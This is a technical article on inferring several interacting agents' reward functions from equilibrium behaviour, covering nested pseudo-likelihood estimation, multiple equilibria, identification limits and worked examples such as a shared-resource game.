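# Inferring the Rewards of Several Interacting AI Agents from Their Equilibrium Behaviour: Nested Pseudo-Likelihood and Multiple Equilibria

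## The problem, the game model and a small example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's reward function, the score it tries to maximise, from a record of its behaviour. The classic version has one agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. Many environments contain several agents, such as bidding programs in an online market, cars at a junction, or rangers and poachers in a reserve. Each agent's behaviour then depends on both its own reward and what the other agents do, so an analyst who wants to recover the rewards has to separate these two influences.

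For each period, the data record the state that every agent could see (such as the size of a fish stock, the positions of the cars, or which firms already operate in a town) and the action each agent took. The data do not include rewards. To infer them, the analyst usually writes each agent's reward as a formula with a few unknown numbers, the reward parameters θ, and looks for the θ that best accounts for the data.

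An analyst can infer rewards from actions only by assuming something about how agents choose actions given their rewards. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) explicitly includes an assumed model of behaviour in the problem. With several agents, the usual assumption is an equilibrium, in which every agent does the best it can given what the others do. According to *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023), the rewards must then explain both how each agent behaves and the joint behaviour as a solution of the game.

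Econometricians have worked on the same problem, which they call estimating dynamic discrete games, since the early 2000s. The agents are mostly firms, and the rewards are their profits.

### Why fitting one agent at a time fails

A tempting shortcut is to run a single-agent method on each agent in turn and fold the others into the environment. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, spell out what this delivers. Suppose agent 1's true reward r₁(s, a₁, a₂) depends on the state and on both agents' actions. The single-agent method then targets

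r̄₁(s, a₁) = Σ r₁(s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s), summed over a₂,

which is the reward averaged over whatever policy π₂ the other agent happened to follow. Agent 1's wants and agent 2's habits are now mixed in one number, and the number is good for prediction only as long as the habits last.

Lin and colleagues compared the single-agent and multi-agent approaches on a toy soccer game. Two players move on a grid of four rows and five columns, and if they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. The analyst knows both players' policies and has to work out where player A scores. The multi-agent estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards. In a harder variant with a "shoot" action, the single-agent estimates were mostly far from the true rewards and did not reasonably reflect A's chance of scoring from each square.

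Averaging over the opponent's actions cannot be the whole explanation, because it leaves the reward unchanged in the simpler variant, where the reward depends only on the state. Lin and colleagues speculate that the single-agent method misses information contained in the equilibrium. Their equations support this, since the multi-agent program requires the reward to make both players' policies optimal, while the single-agent program requires this only for player A's policy. Still, the evidence comes from one simulated zero-sum game in which the analyst knows the policies exactly from the start.

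Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, point out that a reward can explain an agent's behaviour perfectly in one interaction and still mispredict the same agent once its opponent switches strategy. Avoiding this requires modelling the game explicitly, but that is not always enough, because some logs leave the rewards ambiguous under any method.

### The game

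Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, give the model in the form that estimation needs. There are N agents and time runs in discrete periods. At the start of a period all agents see the state x. Each agent i also sees a private shock εᵢ, a list with one number for each action open to it, which neither the other agents nor the analyst can see. All agents then choose at the same moment. If the joint action is a, agent i receives

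Πᵢ(a, x) + εᵢ(aᵢ),

and the state moves to x′ with probability f(x′ | a, x). Every agent maximises its expected sum of payoffs, with a payoff t periods ahead weighted by βᵗ for some discount factor β between 0 and 1. The unknown θ sits inside Π.

In Aguirregabiria and Mira's example, the agents are supermarkets that decide each period whether to operate in a small town. An open store earns θ_R·S/(2 + n)², where S is the market size and n is the number of open rivals. It pays a fixed cost, plus an entry cost if it was closed the period before. The state is the market size and which stores were open last period. The unknowns are θ_R and the two kinds of cost.

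Four assumptions make the model tractable, and each of them excludes something.

- The shock adds to the payoff. It does not multiply it or interact with what the others do.
- Shocks are fresh every period and influence the next state only through the actions. An agent with a lasting trait that the analyst cannot see breaks this assumption.
- One agent's shock carries no information about another's. Two fishermen who both react to weather missing from the log would break it.
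- The states and the actions are finite in number.

Agents play Markov strategies, in which the action depends only on the current state and the current shock. Past play can affect the action only through the state. This rules out threats such as "if you cheat today, I will punish you for a month", unless the state records the cheating.

Seen from outside, an agent with a hidden shock behaves randomly. Its choice probabilities Pᵢ(aᵢ | x) give the chance of each action in each state, and machine learning calls the same object a stochastic policy. Write P for the whole collection, all agents and all states. P is all that agent i needs to know about its rivals. Its expected payoff from action aᵢ is

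πᵢ(aᵢ, x; P) = Σ [∏ⱼ≠ᵢ Pⱼ(aⱼ | x)] Πᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, x),

summed over the joint actions a₋ᵢ of the other agents, and the same weights turn f into the transition probabilities that agent i faces. With these in hand agent i has an ordinary single-agent decision problem. Let vᵢ(aᵢ, x; θ, P) be the value of an action in that problem, future included, before the shock. The agent takes the action with the largest vᵢ + εᵢ. The probability, over draws of the shock, that this action is aᵢ defines the best-response mapping Ψᵢ(aᵢ | x; θ, P).

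A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies that are best responses to one another. In terms of choice probabilities it is a fixed point:

P = Ψ(θ, P).

If all agents expect P, they produce P. Because Ψ is continuous and the set of possible probabilities is closed, bounded and convex, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one such P exists. Aguirregabiria and Mira simplify the computation by using a Ψ that assumes agent i will also follow P from the next period on. Evaluating Ψ then requires solving a system of linear equations instead of a full dynamic program. They prove that this version has the same fixed points as the one in which agent i fully optimises.

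Brouwer's theorem allows more than one fixed point. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, call multiple equilibria generic in this model. One set of conditions that guarantees a single equilibrium is a finite horizon, identical firms and a rule that only one firm can invest per period. If any of these three conditions fails, there can be multiple equilibria.

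### Hidden payoffs and deliberate randomness

The model so far leaves the distribution of the shocks open. The most convenient choice is the type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with independent draws for each action. Take a single agent first, and let Q(x, a) be the value of action a in state x before the shock. If the agent always picks the largest Q(x, a) + ε(a), and the shocks have scale σ, then

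P(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(x, b)/σ), summed over all actions b.

Economists call this formula multinomial logit; in machine learning it is the softmax. The expected value of the best option has a closed form as well. With mean-zero shocks it equals σ log Σ exp(Q(x, b)/σ). Putting that expression where the ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum yields the "soft" Bellman equation, which determines Q:

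Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + β Σ p(x′ | x, a) · σ log Σ exp(Q(x′, b)/σ),

with the outer sum over next states x′, the inner one over actions b, and p the transition probability.

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning leads to the same equations without a hidden shock. The agent's objective instead includes a bonus for randomness, σ times the entropy H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) of its action probabilities q, so in each state it maximises Σ q(a)Q(a) + σH(q). Setting the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives Q(a) − σ log q(a) = constant. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/σ), which is the softmax, and the maximised objective is again σ log Σ exp(Q(b)/σ).

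Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for the same reward and discount factor, a model with mean-zero Gumbel shocks of scale one and a model with an entropy weight of one give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories.

That theorem concerns one decision maker. It extends to games because each agent faces a single-agent problem once the others' choice probabilities are fixed. Bergerault and colleagues give the formula for a one-shot game. If agent 1 plays a with probability μ(a), agent 2 plays b with probability proportional to exp(η Σ μ(a) r₂(a, b)), where η corresponds to 1/σ. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bases an IRL method for Markov games on an equilibrium of such logistic best responses. The econometric model with Gumbel shocks and the entropy-regularised IRL model therefore have the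 same form, and a result on estimating one may also apply to the other.

In the econometric interpretation, the agent always takes the best action given a part of its payoff that the analyst cannot see, so it never randomises. In the entropy interpretation, the agent values mixing its actions for its own sake. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the entropy interpretation odd as an account of people, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Kang notes that no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two interpretations.

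If the agent is a program trained with an entropy bonus, deliberate randomness is the correct description, and the analyst may be able to look up the bonus's weight. For a firm or a human driver, hidden payoffs are more plausible. The choice between these explanations matters when the analyst goes beyond fitting the log, because a hidden payoff is part of what the agent earns and may change when the rules of the game change, whereas an entropy weight is a training setting that has no obvious reason to change with them.

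### A shared resource with three equilibria

A very small game can show the main difficulty. It adapts an example from *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, 2010), a comment on Aguirregabiria and Mira's article of the same title. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler designed the example to make an iterative estimator converge to the wrong rewards. Their agents are two firms that decide whether to be active in a market. Here, two agents simultaneously decide each period whether to use a shared resource, such as a fishing ground or a radio channel.

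An agent that stays out gets 0. An agent that uses the resource gets a private payoff u, drawn afresh each period from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, plus θ if the other agent uses it too. The true θ is −2, so when both use the resource, each does worse than if it had stayed out, whatever its draw. Nothing carries over from one period to the next, so there is no state to track and discounting doesn't matter. P therefore consists of two numbers, P₁ and P₂, the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 use the resource.

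Agent 1 does not know what agent 2 will do, only that it uses the resource with probability P₂. Using is therefore worth u + θP₂ on average, and agent 1 uses the resource when u > −θP₂. For a uniform draw this happens with probability

P₁ = 1 + θP₂,

kept within 0 and 1: if the right-hand side is negative, P₁ is 0. By symmetry P₂ = 1 + θP₁, with the same limits. (The uniform draw makes this response a straight line instead of a softmax curve, which keeps the arithmetic easy.)

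With θ = −2, agent 1's response is P₁ = 1 − 2P₂ when P₂ is below one half and 0 otherwise, and agent 2's response has the same form. If both probabilities are below one half, then P₁ = 1 − 2P₂ and P₂ = 1 − 2P₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives P₁ = 1 − 2(1 − 2P₁), so P₁ = P₂ = 1/3. If P₂ is one half or more, agent 1 never uses the resource and agent 2's best response is to always use it, which gives the equilibrium (0, 1). Swapping the agents gives (1, 0). These cases cover every possibility, so the game has exactly three equilibria.

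Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler use a draw that is uniform over almost all of the range from 0 to 1 but has thin normal tails, so every action keeps some positive probability. With these tails, the two lopsided equilibria lie slightly inside the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) and approach them as the tails shrink. The symmetric equilibrium is at 1/(1 − θ), which is 1/3.

| Equilibrium (P₁, P₂) | Both use | Exactly one uses | Neither uses | Average payoff of agent 1 | Average payoff of agent 2 |
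|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/9 of periods | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| (1, 0) | never | always | never | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | never | always | never | 0 | 1/2 |

One value of θ supports three patterns of behaviour. An observer of the first would see two cautious agents who still collide in one period out of nine. An observer of the second might well conclude that agent 1 values the resource and agent 2 does not, even though their rewards are identical. Any θ of −1 or below could produce the lopsided logs, so an observer could learn little from them about the size of θ.

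The example also shows how single-agent fitting fails. Suppose an analyst ignores agent 2 when fitting a log from the symmetric equilibrium. Agent 1 uses the resource a third of the time, so the analyst infers that use carries a constant penalty of 2/3, because 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. This fits the log perfectly. But if agent 2 were removed, the fitted model would still predict use a third of the time, while the real agent 1 would always use the resource. If agent 2 instead always used the resource, the model would again predict one third, but agent 1 would never use it.

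### Why full maximum likelihood is hard

The textbook way to estimate θ is maximum likelihood: choose the θ under which the log was most probable. When every θ has a single equilibrium the recipe is clear, if laborious. Solve the game at a trial θ, read off the choice probabilities, compute the probability of the log, and move to a better θ. When some θ has several equilibria, "the probability of the log at θ" has several values. Aguirregabiria and Mira define the estimator by taking the best of them:

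θ̂ = the θ that maximises { the largest value of Σ log Ψᵢ(aᵢₜ | xₜ; θ, P) over all P with P = Ψ(θ, P) },

where the sum runs over all agents and all recorded periods. This presumes that the whole log comes from one equilibrium, an assumption that needs a check of its own. Granted that, the estimator has the properties a statistician would want: it converges on the true θ as data accumulate, and it is efficient. The trouble lies in the inner maximisation, which needs the complete set of equilibria at every θ the search visits.

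Missing an equilibrium can ruin the estimate. Suppose the true θ is −2 and the log comes from the symmetric equilibrium, P = (1/3, 1/3), and is long enough for both agents' frequencies of use to be almost exactly 1/3. The average log-likelihood per period at these values is about −1.27, the highest any θ can achieve. But if the analyst's solver returns only (1, 0) whenever θ is below −1, the computed likelihood at the true θ is zero, because agent 2 never uses the resource in that equilibrium but uses it a third of the time in the log. The search then moves to values between −1 and 0, where the only equilibrium is the symmetric one, with each agent using the resource with probability 1/(1 − θ). The fit improves steadily as θ falls towards −1, where the predicted frequency is 1/2 and the log-likelihood is about −1.39. The analyst would report something close to −1, half the true penalty, and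 would get no error message.

You can easily list every equilibrium by hand in a game with two unknown probabilities, but not in realistic games. The computation needed to find even one equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Aguirregabiria and Mira warn that finding all of them can be very difficult even in relatively simple dynamic games. Aguirregabiria and colleagues mention a standard industry model with ten firms and twenty quality levels, which has more than ten trillion states. The search over θ repeats the whole equilibrium computation at each step.

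The methods that get around this grew out of single-agent work. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Its nested fixed point algorithm searches over θ in an outer loop and solves the decision problem for each candidate θ in an inner loop. With only one agent, the inner problem has a unique solution, so the likelihood is always well defined, but solving it repeatedly takes a lot of computation.

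In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993), Hotz and Miller showed how to estimate θ without solving the decision problem. The value of an action can often be written as an easily computed function of θ and the probabilities of future choices. The analyst estimates those probabilities from observed choice frequencies and uses the estimates in place of the true values. Hotz and Miller tried the method on survey data about contraception and fertility.

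Machine learning took up the question independently when Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, partly to model how animals and people learn and partly to give artificial agents a reward when nobody can write one down. Softmax versions followed later that decade, and Rawat and Rust recount how the two literatures converged on similar mathematics.

Aguirregabiria and Mira extended the choice-probability idea to games in 2007, alongside several other groups of econometricians. A given θ may have many equilibria, but θ and P together determine a unique best response, Ψ(θ, P). An analyst who estimates P from the log can therefore compute a likelihood for any trial θ without solving for an equilibrium, which saves computing time, and without guessing which equilibrium the agents were playing.

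## What the data can and cannot reveal about rewards

Several values of θ may maximise the likelihood, even if the analyst can compute it at every trial θ. With an endless log, the analyst would know the choice probabilities P and the transition probabilities f exactly. The data identify the rewards if only one set of rewards could have produced that P. Usually many sets could have, and the analyst has to rule out most of them by assumption.

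Multiple equilibria do not cause this particular problem. Each agent was responding to the P in the log, whatever other equilibria the game has, and given P it faces a single-agent decision problem. Much of the ambiguity exists even with one agent.

### From choice probabilities to action values

With Gumbel shocks of scale σ, the analyst can run the softmax formula backwards. In the log of the ratio of two choice probabilities the denominators cancel, which leaves

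v(a, x) − v(b, x) = σ [log P(a | x) − log P(b | x)].

If an agent takes action a three times as often as b in some state, then a is worth σ log 3, or about 1.1σ, more than b in that state. This step is called the Hotz–Miller inversion, after *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*. It does not depend on the Gumbel distribution. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, write it for a general continuous shock distribution G as

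v(a, x) = v(K, x) + q_a(P(x); G),

where K is a reference action and G alone determines the functions q. Hotz, Miller and colleagues, in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, describe the result as a one-to-one mapping between action values and choice probabilities.

The inversion gives only the differences between values, not their levels. Adding 10 to the value of every action in a state doesn't change any choices, so we cannot recover the 10 from choice data. This also makes these models easier to solve because, as Rawat and Rust note, a solver can find the right policy even if it gets the level of the value function wrong.

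Every action must also have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the shared-resource game, using the resource is worth θP₂ more to agent 1 than staying out, before counting its private draw. Inverting the choice probability for a uniform draw gives θP₂ = P₁ − 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, this becomes θ/3 = −2/3, so θ = −2. The lopsided equilibria have probabilities of 0 and 1, so we can infer from them only that θ ≤ −1.

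### One agent: what the analyst must fix in advance

An action's value includes everything that happens afterwards, so the analyst still has to separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows. A small example shows how much this step leaves undetermined. An agent decides each period whether to fish or wait. The stock is low in the period after fishing and full in the period after waiting. The agent fishes half the time when the stock is full and a tenth of the time when it is low. The shocks are Gumbel with mean zero and scale one.

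The inversion shows that fishing and waiting have equal value when the stock is full, and that fishing is worth 2.20 less than waiting when it is low. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 0 for waiting. The softmax model implies V(x) = v(wait, x) − log P(wait | x), where V(x) is the value of being in state x before the shock arrives. Waiting has the same value in both states, because it gives a reward of 0 and leads to a full stock from either. Hence V(full) − V(low) = log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. Fishing therefore lowers the agent's discounted future value by 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53, so fishing a full stock must give an immediate reward of 0.53 to be as good as waiting. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0 would instead infer a reward of 0 for fishing a full stock.

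| Immediate reward | Discount factor 0.9, waiting pays 0 | Discount factor 0, waiting pays 0 | Discount factor 0.9, shaped | Log of the policy, any discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, full stock | 0.53 | 0 | 1.53 | −0.69 |
| Wait, full stock | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| Fish, low stock | −1.67 | −2.20 | −1.67 | −2.30 |
| Wait, low stock | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.11 |

All four columns produce exactly the same behaviour. Magnac and Thesmar prove that once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution and the payoffs of the reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. Their proof covers a two-period model, and they note that the result extends to any finite number of periods. Different assumptions give different rewards that fit equally well. Magnac and Thesmar also cite the econometrician Charles Manski's observation that for any forward-looking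 model, a model with a discount factor of 0 fits the choice data equally well. These different rewards predict different behaviour once the environment changes. If the stock recovered whatever the agent did, the agent in the first column would fish a full stock 63% of the time, while the agent in the second column would still do so 50% of the time.

The third column comes from potential-based reward shaping. Pick any number c(x) for each state and add

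c(x) − β Σ f(x′ | x, a) c(x′), summed over next states x′,

to the reward. (The table uses c = 1 for a full stock and c = 0 for a low one.) The agent gains c(x) now and loses βc(x′) for the state it moves to, but it then gains c(x′) a period later, which cancels the loss. Over a whole lifetime only c of the starting state remains, and no action can change that. According to van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity when the discount factor and the softmax model are given: two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term. One member of this family is the logarithm of the policy itself, shown in the last column. It makes the value of every state zero, so the future drops out of the agent's decision and any discount factor will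 do.

Fixing the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero, removes the free choice of c. In a one-period model this normalisation is harmless, because the data still determine the difference in reward between any two actions. Magnac and Thesmar show that this no longer holds when the future matters. With a full stock, the reward for fishing exceeds the reward for waiting by 0.53 in the first column of the table and by 1.43 in the third. Given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the data do determine the difference in value between two plans. The first is to take the action now and the reference action next period, and the second is to take the reference action in both periods, with optimal behaviour afterwards in either case. For fishing a full stock with a discount factor of 0.9, this difference is 0.53 in every column.

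Setting the reference action's reward to zero is reasonable if that action is a true outside option, such as not entering a market. It is doubtful if the action is closing a supermarket and the owner can sell the building at a price that varies with the state. Only some predictions remain correct when the normalisation is wrong.

The data also don't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling both σ and every reward doesn't change the policy. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set σ to one and measure rewards in units of σ.

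Analysts can sometimes estimate the discount factor, β, if they know more about the rewards. Magnac and Thesmar require the plan comparison to have the same value in two states. Subtracting one state's equation from the other's then leaves a linear equation in β. This works only if the action changes the future differently in the two states. It would fail in the fishing example, because from either state fishing leads to a low stock and waiting leads to a full one. Two common modelling devices, a final period and a state that the agent can never leave, are not enough by themselves to identify the discount factor. If agents of two hidden types produced the log, the analyst could attribute almost any behaviour to one type and adjust the other to fit.

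### Why games leave more unknowns

A second agent introduces another source of ambiguity. *Asymptotic least squares estimators for dynamic games* (Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, 2008) derives the equations that characterise Markov equilibria and uses them to find conditions under which the data identify the rewards. Identification is difficult because there are more unknown rewards than equations.

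In a game with two agents, four states and two actions per agent, each agent has one free choice probability per state, because its two probabilities sum to one. The data therefore supply 2 × 4 = 8 equations. Each agent's reward can depend on the state and on both agents' actions, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 unknowns per agent and 32 in all. Setting each agent's reward for one of its actions to zero, whatever the other agent does, halves the total to 16, which is still twice the number of equations.

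With N agents, A actions per agent and m states, there are N(A − 1)m free probabilities and, after the normalisation, N(A − 1)m·Aᴺ⁻¹ unknown rewards. The unknown rewards therefore outnumber the free probabilities by a factor of Aᴺ⁻¹, which is 81 for five agents with three actions each.

Agent 1's choices depend only on the average of r₁(a₁, a₂, x) over agent 2's actions, weighted by P₂. If an analyst raises agent 1's reward for one of agent 2's actions and lowers it for the other so that this average stays the same, agent 1's behaviour does not change.

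The shared-resource game has this problem once the analyst stops assuming that the reward for using the resource alone is exactly u. If the reward is u + α when an agent uses the resource alone and u + α + θ when both agents use it, the symmetric log gives α + θ/3 = −2/3. The true values, α = 0 and θ = −2, satisfy this equation, but so do α = −2/3 and θ = 0, the constant penalty that an analyst who ignores agent 2 would infer.

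### Restrictions that close the gap

Economists most often rely on an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects one agent's reward and not the other's. For example, with two supermarkets, the state might record which of them was open last period. Whether a store has to pay an entry cost depends on its own past status, while its rival's past status matters to it only for predicting what the rival will do now. Each store then has four unknown rewards (two for its own past status times two for the rival's current action) and four equations, one per state, for a total of eight unknowns and eight equations. The equations have a unique solution only if the rival's past status changes how likely the rival is to open. If it doesn't, the two equations for a given own status have the same left-hand side, so the second doesn't help determine the rewards.

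In the shared-resource game, suppose the log also covers days on which agent 2 alone pays a fee of 0.2 for using the resource. One equilibrium on those days is P₁ = 0.2 and P₂ = 0.4. Agent 2 uses the resource more than before despite the fee, because agent 1 uses it less. Agent 1's behaviour gives a second equation, α + 0.4θ = −0.8. Together with α + θ/3 = −2/3, it yields θ = −2 and α = 0.

Symmetry can also help. If both agents have the same reward function, the 16 unknowns shrink to 8. But this doesn't help the analyst if the agents also behave symmetrically, because the 8 probabilities are then only 4 numbers that each appear twice. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) gives an example in which symmetry does help. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Both get 3 if they both hunt stag, 1 if they both hunt hare, and 0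 if they choose differently. Their entropy weights differ, so in equilibrium they hunt stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. (These probabilities fit a weight of 2 for the first hunter and 1 for the second, although the paper gives 0.5 for the first.) Because the hunters share one payoff table but face partners who behave differently, the analyst gets two separate equations. From these, the analyst can work out that the payoff for stag is about 3 higher than for hare when the partner hunts stag, and about 1 lower when the partner hunts hare, but cannot recover the four payoffs themselves.

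Using the usual reward formula with a few parameters θ also reduces the number of unknowns. If the formula is linear in θ, then for a given P the difference in value between opening and staying closed is a weighted sum of the parameters, with weights the analyst can compute from P and f. Each state gives one such equation, and the data identify θ if enough of the equations are independent. Van der Laan and colleagues mention work of this kind by Bajari and co-authors, who use a parametric reward in dynamic games but don't assume a form for the choice and transition probabilities.

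Any equations left over after solving for θ can be used to test the model. For example, an analyst might have only the log from the days with the fee, not know about the fee, and assume α = 0 and a common θ. Agent 1's behaviour then implies θ = (0.2 − 1)/0.4 = −2, while agent 2's implies θ = (0.4 − 1)/0.2 = −3. Because the two values differ, the analyst can tell that the model is wrong, but not which part of it is wrong. This test is unavailable when a model has exactly as many unknowns as equations.

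Freihaut and Ramponi consider a much stronger restriction for zero-sum games, that the reward is a sum of one term for each agent's action. The analyst can then recover the reward up to an additive constant. But the other agent's current action never changes which of an agent's own actions gives the higher immediate reward, so the agents interact strategically only through their effect on the next state. The shared-resource game does not satisfy this restriction.

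### Reward sets under Nash play

Much of the IRL literature on games assumes exact Nash play without private shocks, which makes the ambiguity worse. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since no agent can gain by deviating. In the softmax model, an all-zero reward predicts that every action is equally likely, which is inconsistent with almost any log. Because of the shocks, action frequencies show how much better one action is than another, whereas without them the data show only which actions are best.

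One response is to report every reward that is consistent with the observed play, called the feasible reward set. Freihaut and Ramponi show how large this set can be. Suppose the analyst sees both hunters always choosing stag. The feasible set then contains all payoffs under which neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. It puts no constraint on the payoffs when both hunt hare. One feasible table gives both hunters −1 in that case and 0 when they choose differently, so stag is always the better choice and both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Another feasible table adds equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare. In the original game, a hunter whose partner switches to hare does best to switch too, but under either of these tables the hunter does best to keep hunting stag.

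Freihaut and Ramponi propose keeping only rewards that support all the equilibria of the original game, but an analyst who has seen only one equilibrium does not know the others. They also study entropy-regularised games, which they take to have a single equilibrium, though some games have several at some entropy weights.

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, work out how much data it takes to estimate the feasible set in one-shot games with two players, n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. The players draw their actions independently from the same equilibrium in every round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated set must be within ε of the true one in Hausdorff distance, so that every point of either set has a point of the other within ε. The rates are minimax, meaning the best any method can guarantee in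 the worst case.

If the agents play an exact Nash equilibrium, no fixed number of observed rounds can guarantee that an analyst will learn which rewards are feasible. Suppose player 2 always plays the same action and player 1 always plays its second action. Player 1's reward for the second action must then be at least as high as for the first. If player 1 instead plays its first action with some tiny probability π, the two rewards must be equal, because a player in a Nash equilibrium never plays an inferior action. Rewards of −1 for the first action and 1 for the second are therefore feasible in the first case but far from feasible in the second. The analyst can't tell the cases apart without seeing the rare action at least once. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 rounds if π is one in a thousand and about 3 million if π is one in a million, and π can be arbitrarily small.

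Barbara and colleagues offer two ways out. If the analyst knows that every action in use has a probability of at least π_min, the number of rounds needed is of the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The part with π_min is the cost of seeing every action that the players use, and the rest is the cost of estimating how often they use it. Alternatively, the analyst can allow for approximate equilibria, in which a player may fall short of its best payoff by up to α. The number of rounds is then of the order of (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α) when ε is small, so demanding play twice as close to optimal doubles the data. A simple method achieves both rates: count how often each player takes each action and return all payoffs for which these frequencies form an equilibrium.

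More data make the estimate of the set more accurate but do not shrink the set, which always includes the all-zero payoffs. Assuming exact Nash play is also risky for software agents. If an agent explores at random once in a thousand rounds, the analyst must then conclude that its exploratory actions are as rewarding as its usual one.

### Changing the environment or the opponents

Observing the same agent under different conditions shrinks the set of possible rewards without any assumption about their form. Freihaut and Ramponi credit Cao and co-authors (2021) with conditions under which the data determine the reward of a single agent with an entropy bonus, up to a constant. One such condition is that the agent is observed in two sufficiently different environments.

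The fishing example shows why. Suppose the agent also works in a second fishery, where the stock is always full next period whether or not the agent fishes. Its choice then has no effect on the future, so the log-odds of fishing equal the difference in immediate rewards. With a full stock, the agent from the first column of the table would fish 63% of the time and the agent from the third column 81%, although they behave identically in the original fishery. A shaping term leaves behaviour unchanged in both fisheries only if c is the same for a full and a low stock, which means it adds the same constant to every reward.

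In games, observing agent 1 against different opponent policies helps identify its rewards. From each policy, the analyst can recover one average of agent 1's rewards over the opponent's actions. If the opponent has two actions, two policies that mix them differently are enough to recover both rewards behind the average, under the single-agent assumptions. The calculation becomes fragile when the opponent rarely takes some action, because the error bound in Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis has the probability of that action in the denominator. The log therefore contains little information about rewards in situations that rarely arise.

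The method requires agent 1 to keep the same reward and respond optimally to each opponent. A trained policy with frozen weights may fail the second condition, because it was a best response only to the opponents it was trained against. To gain new information, the analyst needs either an agent that adapts to each opponent or several agents trained with the same reward against different opponents.

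### What an analyst can check when the agents are AI systems

To infer a single set of rewards from a log of a game, an analyst must specify a discount factor, the shock distribution and its scale, the reward of one action in every state, and a restriction on how the other agents' actions affect the reward. The model also assumes that the agents know the true transition probabilities and that the analyst knows when the agents make decisions. In *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, Blevins (2025) notes that economists routinely set the time between decisions equal to the time between observations, even where no natural decision interval exists. Using Rust's bus data, he finds that estimating how often decisions occur can avoid bias in the estimated costs.

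When the agents are programs, an analyst can replace some of these assumptions with facts. Software usually acts in discrete steps, and the log can record each one. The discount factor is a setting of the training algorithm, so anyone with access to the training configuration can look it up. However, it describes the agent's behaviour only if training came close to the optimum for that setting. With access to the model, the analyst can read the action probabilities directly instead of estimating them from frequencies, and can check whether a rare action has probability zero.

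The analyst can fix the units of the reward if both the entropy weight σ used in training and the sampling temperature T are known. The entropy weight shapes the policy the agent learns, and the sampling temperature rescales that policy when the agent runs. Dividing the logits Q/σ by T gives log-odds of (Q(a) − Q(b))/(σT), so the analyst has to multiply the log-odds by σT to recover differences in value. If T is not 1, the agent also follows a different policy from the one used to compute the future value in Q.

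None of this reveals the reward of the reference action or separates the effects of the other agents' actions. In Freihaut and Ramponi's hunting example, the analyst knows both policies and both entropy weights exactly but still cannot recover the payoffs.

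## Checking whether the records come from one equilibrium

The identification argument assumed that the choice probabilities P, which every agent was responding to, were known. In practice the analyst estimates P from frequencies in the log. Few single logs are long enough, so analysts usually combine records from many towns, junctions or training runs. If the agents behaved differently across these records, the combined frequencies may not match how they behaved in any of them.

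Aguirregabiria and Mira assume that the agents play one equilibrium within each group of records that the analyst can identify, such as all the towns in one region. They also assume that the agents expect to keep playing it, which matters because the value of an action today depends on what everyone will do later. Different groups may play different equilibria as long as θ is the same in all of them. The agents may also switch equilibrium partway through the records, provided the analyst knows when they switched and whether the agents expected the switch.

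### What pooling does to the estimate

Suppose half the records of the shared-resource game come from places in the equilibrium (1, 0), where only agent 1 uses the resource, and half from places in the equilibrium (0, 1), where only agent 2 does. The pooled frequencies are (0.5, 0.5). Solving 0.5 = 1 + 0.5θ gives θ = −1, but the true value is −2.

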